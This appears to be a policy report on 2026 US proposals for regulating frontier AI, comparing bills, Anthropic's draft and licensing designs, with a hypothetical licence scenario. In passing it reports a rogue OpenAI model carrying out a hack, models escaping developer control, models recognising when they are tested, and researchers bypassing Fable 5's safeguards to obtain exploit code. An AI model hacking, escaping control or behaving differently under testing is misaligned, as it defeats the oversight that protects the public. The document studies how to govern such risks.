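Two House bills with different origins came out on July 23, 2026. One is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsors with members of both parties. It would set national rules for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article does not mention a government power to block a model.

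The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Judging by the dates and official reasons, only the Kill Switch bill looks like a response to that incident. The FRONTIER Act came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which was already circulating in draft in early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

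### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore use a threshold that California chose for disclosure rules to determine when the government can block a release, which is a much harder decision.

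Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

To block the model, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

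Another of Hashim's main criticisms is that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objects that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter, whereas California's DMV could tighten its evidence requirements for driverless cars without a new law.

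The company defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

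### Amodei's plan and the proposed ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace of progress generally. Under such a law, the government could block risky training instead of waiting until a finished model was ready for release. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

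The waiting period is the only restriction that would apply to every company without anyone first proving a danger. It also has a fixed end. Amodei rejects a general pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily.

Anthropic's essay and its October draft came out six weeks apart and differ on how readily the government should be able to intervene. The essay describes principles, while the draft is legal text whose exact burden of proof would determine how often the government could act. Until Anthropic publishes a revised bill, the draft is better evidence of how the company would want a court to apply the power.

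The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would leave much less to case-by-case judgement. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

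| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what evidence | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, under the main provisions its sponsors describe | Audits and risk assessments would inform regulators | Does not apply |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The federal government | Signs that a model is risky | Described as a shutdown or a restriction |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent and catastrophic risk | A matter for the court |
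| Amodei's plan | The government, during training | Risk assessments and outside tests | 60 to 90 days for the automatic wait; no period given for a block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | A system's abilities or "precursor" traits | A ban, with a pause on other advanced development |

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and could pass an AI bill, though the White House may resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

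### The dispute over licensing

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the companies that already have licences. AEI, a free-market think tank, warned that a government licensing system could come to protect established firms from competition, and preferred industry standards developed from experience. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself.

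The cost of compliance is part of this argument. If tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 10 per cent. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its main duties would fall only on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. This answers the objection for small companies well below the frontier, but less fully for a company about to reach it. Even so, a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the tests too.

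Delay and access to officials may matter more than fees. An established company knows whom to call and may already have helped design the tests. Officials might also base a safety test on models from two or three companies, much as California based its minimum mileage on its first permit holders. The choice of early partners could also favour large customers, who could then protect their systems or build products before their competitors saw the model. But such advantages need not last. The FAA, for example, dropped its requirement that drone operators hold a pilot's licence.

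Another objection is that licensing gives politicians too much power. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including control over what a model may tell its users. It cites China, where the state can veto AI products. The Center for American Progress has a similar fear about Trump, and imagines officials giving only one political party early access to a model. Neither group offers evidence that this has happened in the United States, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out because the framework is secret.

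The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic would instead require the government to win its case in court before blocking anything. State rules for driverless cars differ in the same way, since California can restrict a company before a hearing, while Arizona must hold the hearing first. The order matters more for AI if a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, become public before the case is decided, because a court could not then recall every copy.

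Critics also doubt that the government knows enough to judge the models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed and were running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the June order, because a mandatory system would need the kind of government benchmark that the order sets up. But a benchmark for hacking would be of little use in assessing the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, two of the three dangers in Anthropic's draft.

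Finally, opponents argue that restrictions slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, a risk that RANE saw in the June decisions. GPT-5.6 launched publicly less than two weeks late, which is a short delay even in a fast-moving industry. The sudden loss of Fable and Mythos was more serious for customers who had begun to rely on them. Supporters of early intervention accept some delay because the alternative is to wait for an incident. With driverless cars, officials could suspend one company after a crash and then write better rules, but they may not get that chance if the first serious failure of an AI model kills thousands of people.

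## How early frontier AI decisions should be made and reviewed

California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the streets with one order, and US export controls stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just as abruptly in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. Anthropic could disable them because it hosted both models and customers never held the weights. If it had published the weights, no order could have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

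### Where the comparison with cars holds

Much of the evidence from the car and drone cases is about how officials behave, and officials deciding on AI will probably behave similarly, for example by reusing the text of earlier decisions. The technology itself differs more between AI and those cases, especially if the AI developer publishes the model's weights.

| | Driverless car service | Hosted AI model | Model with public weights |
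|---|---|---|---|
| How officials can stop it | Suspend the permit or limit it to a district | Order the company to switch it off or restrict it | They cannot recall the copies |
| How fast it changes | Cars last for years, though software changes sooner | New models appear within months | Anyone with the skill can retrain a copy |
| How visible harm is | A crash has a place, a time and a number plate | Often only the company's logs link a user to an attack | There may be no logs |
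| Who holds the evidence | The operator, but also police and witnesses | A few developers and some outside testers | The developer before release, anyone afterwards |
| How large one failure could be | A few casualties or a stalled fleet | Potentially all users at once | Potentially all copies, with no central repair |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, and can run open-weight models where nobody is monitoring. The project's November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a regulator orders a hosted model switched off, people may therefore be able to download a comparable one within months.

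Amodei wrote in June that AI advances at "a lightning pace" while policy "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The FAA took 16 months to turn its first general drone proposal into a final rule. On that schedule, a model that led the field when an agency proposed a rule would no longer count as frontier when the rule came out. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a metric that works today, such as the amount of computing used in initial training, may not work a year later. EU and Californian law both rely on that metric, although developers increasingly improve their models by other means after initial training.

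Harm from AI is also harder to trace. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test. If the result is right, a criminal who used the flaw might have done equally well without Fable 5, and investigators would struggle to determine what harm the model had caused.

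Regulators of driverless cars also depended on companies' data, but anyone could see a stalled taxi. Normally, only the developer of a hosted AI model can see what people ask it to do, and testing before release does not fully make up for this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such tests do not reliably predict risk in real use, and models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

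Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. A serious flaw in such a model could affect many of them at once, so it would be more like the shared fault that stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan than the single collision in Tempe. Regulators therefore cannot count on learning what to fix from a series of small accidents.

### Who decides, and whether the decision binds

The deciding body persisted more often than any other feature of the early permits, so governments should choose it with the most care. The June executive order lets the head of the NSA decide which models the order covers. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would instead give $100 million a year and new regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. The choice of body will probably affect which dangers officials look for,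 because an intelligence agency knows far more about hacking than about biology.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the federal government should build expertise now, because it cannot do so in days or even months once the need arises. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly found that most of what would make OpenAI's proposed regulatory system work does not yet exist. Building a regulator early, however, means spending money and hiring scarce experts before anyone knows how large the risks are, and the new body may be hard to close if it turns out to be the wrong one.

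The FAA said its first drone exemptions were for six companies only, then used them to justify many more. An AI regulator could limit this effect by writing down its reasons and stating that an early decision sets no precedent. *Precedent in Agency Adjudication* (2023), in The Regulatory Review, describes similar advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to federal agencies' procedures. The Conference advises agencies to say which decisions are precedents and to state openly when they depart from one. The article also reports that many agencies' rules do not mention precedent, and that two agencies with very large caseloads treat no decision as a precedent and rely on detailed rules.

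A new AI regulator has no detailed rules, so if it says its decisions set no precedent, the next applicant may not know what to prove. Written reasons reduce that uncertainty. Anthropic said the government's letter in June gave no specific details of the security concern, which left other developers unable to tell what they should fix. Officials may still copy their last decision out of habit, but a clear disclaimer makes a different decision easier to justify.

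### Reviews that happen

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves. A programme qualified only if officials had committed in advance to review a policy afresh and had made an organised effort to gather new facts for the review. Five of the 32 promising initiatives qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The federal road safety regulator studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the results to change a rule.

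The researchers started from initiatives already described as reviews, so planned revision is probably even rarer among rules in general. But their search was informal, and they expected others might find more cases.

The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its standards every five years. The EPA often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But the reviews led it to tighten some standards, relax others and change which particles it measured. It first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness. Congress also paid for research aimed at the next review. McCray and colleagues argue that an expected review itself encourages research, since few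 people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule. Similarly, in air safety, the NTSB investigates crashes and the FAA writes the rules. Congress made the NTSB independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 after a dispute over aircraft cargo doors, and by 2010 the authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. But Arizona left the NTSB's two recommendations on driverless cars unanswered for years. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the licensing body to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 90 days.

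A sunset clause sets an expiry date but does not guarantee a serious review. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that such clauses often fail to stop governments from extending emergency laws, and that how well they work depends on the review. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Quandt, 2025) compared several kinds of sunset law in US states from 1963 to 2022 (dates from the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*). It found that expiry dates for whole agencies brought the most consistent gains. Expiry dates for rules helped only where legislators examined the rules properly and let them lapse unless they voted to keep them. The study measured economic effects, so it does not show whether expiry dates make people safer.

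California's 2018 deployment permits for driverless cars had no end date. An AI licence should expire on a set date unless officials renew it and give reasons. Restrictions should expire in the same way, or a cautious first decision could last as long as the FAA's line-of-sight rule. The Great American AI Act would similarly limit its override of state AI laws to three years. Reviews take staff and money, and some officials told McCray and colleagues that their agencies could not afford to re-examine old rules.

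### Permission by stages

Beijing loosened one condition at a time as companies gained experience. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, described a similar idea for medicines called adaptive licensing. Regulators would approve a drug earlier but only for a limited group of patients, monitor its effects more closely, and then revise the licence. The conference where Oye presented this idea also discussed adaptive rules for driverless cars, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

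A developer could offer a hosted model first to vetted organisations, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. But vetted organisations are the users least likely to misuse it, so a month without misuse among them is weak evidence about the public. The FAA's data from drone flights with lookouts had the same weakness. Testers should therefore try to break the safeguards before each new stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes tests during training, which could reveal a danger before the model is finished. These stages and tests delay useful work, including that of security teams that want to use the model to repair their own systems.

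Staged release works less well for public weights, because the step from vetted users to everyone cannot be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing weights only if the model passes concrete tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that researchers develop tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberately retraining a model to cause harm. Researchers and smaller companies would bear much of the burden of withholding weights, since they benefit most from open models.

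### Sanctions between a warning and a ban

California gave the DMV power to restrict a permit without suspending it. The June export controls had no workable equivalent for Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so all customers lost the model until 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 was restored in stages, starting with a group of US organisations on 26 June.

Officials can act on weaker evidence when the restriction is milder. Suppose a danger has probability *p* of being real and, if it is, a restriction costing *C* would prevent harm worth *H*. The restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the possible harm is $1 billion and a full suspension costs $200 million, officials should suspend the model only if the danger is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. If blocking one type of request would prevent the same harm for $20 million,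 a probability above 2 per cent is enough.

Officials need to judge how serious a problem is before they choose a sanction. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find. A regulator could match sanctions to these scores, but officials would then be judging companies by a scale the companies had written, much as Baidu and Pony.ai helped write Beijing's standard for track tests.

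Partial sanctions also have drawbacks. Anthropic's fix for the June bypass blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. And because a mild sanction attracts less attention than a ban, officials may use it too often.

### Incident reports and a deadline for rules

Cruise paid only trivial fines for withholding information about its collision. An AI licence should therefore require prompt and complete reports, and a company that hides something should risk losing its licence. The duty should cover bypasses that have not yet caused harm, just as the NTSB studies near misses in aviation. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant bypasses, but the promise is voluntary. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law requiring incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's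 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The wording of such duties matters. Bullock points out that companies can comply with California's law on safety frameworks by publishing documents with little substance, and cites xAI's as an example. A badly designed count of problems could also penalize the company that looks hardest for them, which was a weakness of California's old disengagement reports. Officials would have to keep some reports secret until companies had fixed the flaws described in them, because full descriptions could help attackers.

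The FAA's waivers show why regulators should have a deadline for turning repeated exceptions into general rules. For example, a law could give an AI regulator 18 months after its third similar decision to propose a rule. Such a deadline would be hard to meet. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agency that certifies AI models must be able to restructure the process as the technology advances, but would normally have to invite public comment on new criteria and send significant rules to the White House for review. The FAA's BVLOS rule for drones has been under White House review since July.

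The FAA missed Congress's deadlines without any obvious penalty. The air pollution reviews suggest a remedy, to let outsiders sue when an agency is late. A deadline may also push officials into adopting a poor test before they understand the technology, so the rule needs its own review date.

### Investment, capture and catastrophe

Companies that spend heavily on a model want to know they will be allowed to sell it. Flückiger discusses how hard it is to balance flexibility and legal stability in experimental laws. McCray and colleagues suspected that firms would often prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing.

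Some evidence on this comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* studied the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs for financial technology companies. Firms that entered it raised 15 per cent more capital, were 50 per cent more likely to raise any, and were more likely to survive. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* attributes part of the benefit to investors' confidence in the regulator's oversight.

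Temporary permission therefore need not deter investors. But these firms were much smaller than the leading AI developers and probably had more to gain from a regulator's attention. The results also cover only benefits to companies and don't show whether their customers were safe. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) quote a Deloitte report in which firms said that admission made them more credible to investors and customers, although the FCA insists that it does not pick winners. In frontier AI, being in the first group admitted could give a developer an advantage over its rivals.

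The EU's AI Act also includes evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of sandboxes. However, *MARLA* (2026) notes that EU legislators have postponed the deadline for national sandboxes from 2026 to August 2027. The sandboxes will therefore come too late to inform the first decisions.

Each regular review also gives companies a chance to weaken the rules. They can afford to send lawyers to every review, while public-interest groups often cannot. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's policy proposals also serve its commercial interests. But companies can also lobby when permanent rules are being written, which is when officials know least. It would help if someone other than the developers controlled who gathers the evidence. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke licences.

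None of this helps if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Some members of Congress want earlier intervention. A September draft from Senate negotiators includes a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the FRONTIER Act contains an emergency authority, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

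The objection is persuasive for public weights and for any model that might help someone kill thousands of people. It supports a strict first decision, but that decision can still be easy to revise. Governments can start with strict conditions and loosen them later, which the car and drone cases suggest is usually easier than tightening them.

If one administration can tighten a rule quickly, the next can loosen it quickly. A law could let the regulator tighten a condition at once but loosen it only after publishing evidence that this is safe. Some conditions would then outlast the reasons for them, as California's ban on heavy driverless trucks may have done. When a strict condition reaches its expiry date, officials should therefore have to publish that evidence or explain why it is still missing.

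### One licence in two versions

Suppose the law requires a US company to get a licence to offer a new hosted model to the public. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold Anthropic proposed in June as one condition for mandatory testing (Quartz, 2026). The table gives two invented versions of the licence. The hard-to-revise version uses the test for withdrawal from Anthropic's October draft, as described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

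| Feature | Hard to revise | Easy to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency that applies criteria written into the statute | An agency that can change the criteria if it publishes its reasons; a separate body studies incidents |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Release to everyone, with no end date; the company may later publish the weights | Hosted access for 12 months, widened in three stages; publishing the weights needs a separate decision |
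| What evidence comes first | A fixed list of tests, run once by an evaluator the company chooses | Tests before each stage, run by an evaluator the agency assigns |
| Who answers for violations and harm | The developer, unless it passed the listed tests | The developer, whether or not it passed the tests |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Reports only of major harm; a court can block the model if it poses an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Reports of serious bypasses within 72 hours; the agency can restrict at once, with a hearing within 14 days |

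Three months after the public launch, a researcher tells the company that anyone with the right prompts can bypass the model's safeguards and get it to write working attacks on a common type of hospital software.

| Day | Hard to revise | Easy to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company learns of the bypass | The same |
| 3 | It works on a repair and has no duty to tell anyone | It reports the bypass, with logs showing that 40 accounts have used it |
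| 4 | The model stays fully available | The agency blocks this type of request for unverified users and warns hospitals |
| 10 | Criminals attack several hospitals; police do not know which model they used | Criminals who got their code before day 4 attack, but some hospitals have updated their software |
| 25 | The company finishes its repair | Outside testers check the repair, and the agency lifts the restriction |
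| 60 | The agency traces the attacks to the model, but a court finds no imminent risk | The agency tells all licence holders to test for the bypass; the order expires in six months unless it becomes a rule |
| One year after the licence began | The licence continues; only Congress can add the new test | The licence ends unless the agency renews it, using what it learned |

Under the second licence, officials get useful information a week before the attacks and a way to act on it. The lesson also reaches other companies, which may have the same weakness.

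The result is different if the bypass turns out to be minor, as Anthropic maintained about the one in June. Under the second licence, legitimate users would lose a useful function for three weeks and gain nothing. Suppose the restriction costs $20 million and the worst likely attack would do $60 million of damage. The restriction would be worthwhile only if the chance of that attack were greater than one in three. Officials who worried about a much larger attack would act on weaker evidence and would sometimes be wrong. The first licence avoids this cost because it lets officials do very little.

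Suppose the company had published the weights before the researcher found the bypass. The agency could still warn hospitals on day 4, but it could not block requests to copies on other people's computers, and the company could not repair those copies. Under the first licence, the company could publish without the further approval that the second requires. If the agency gave that approval and later regretted it, the expiry date, the stages and the partial sanctions would not affect the copies.
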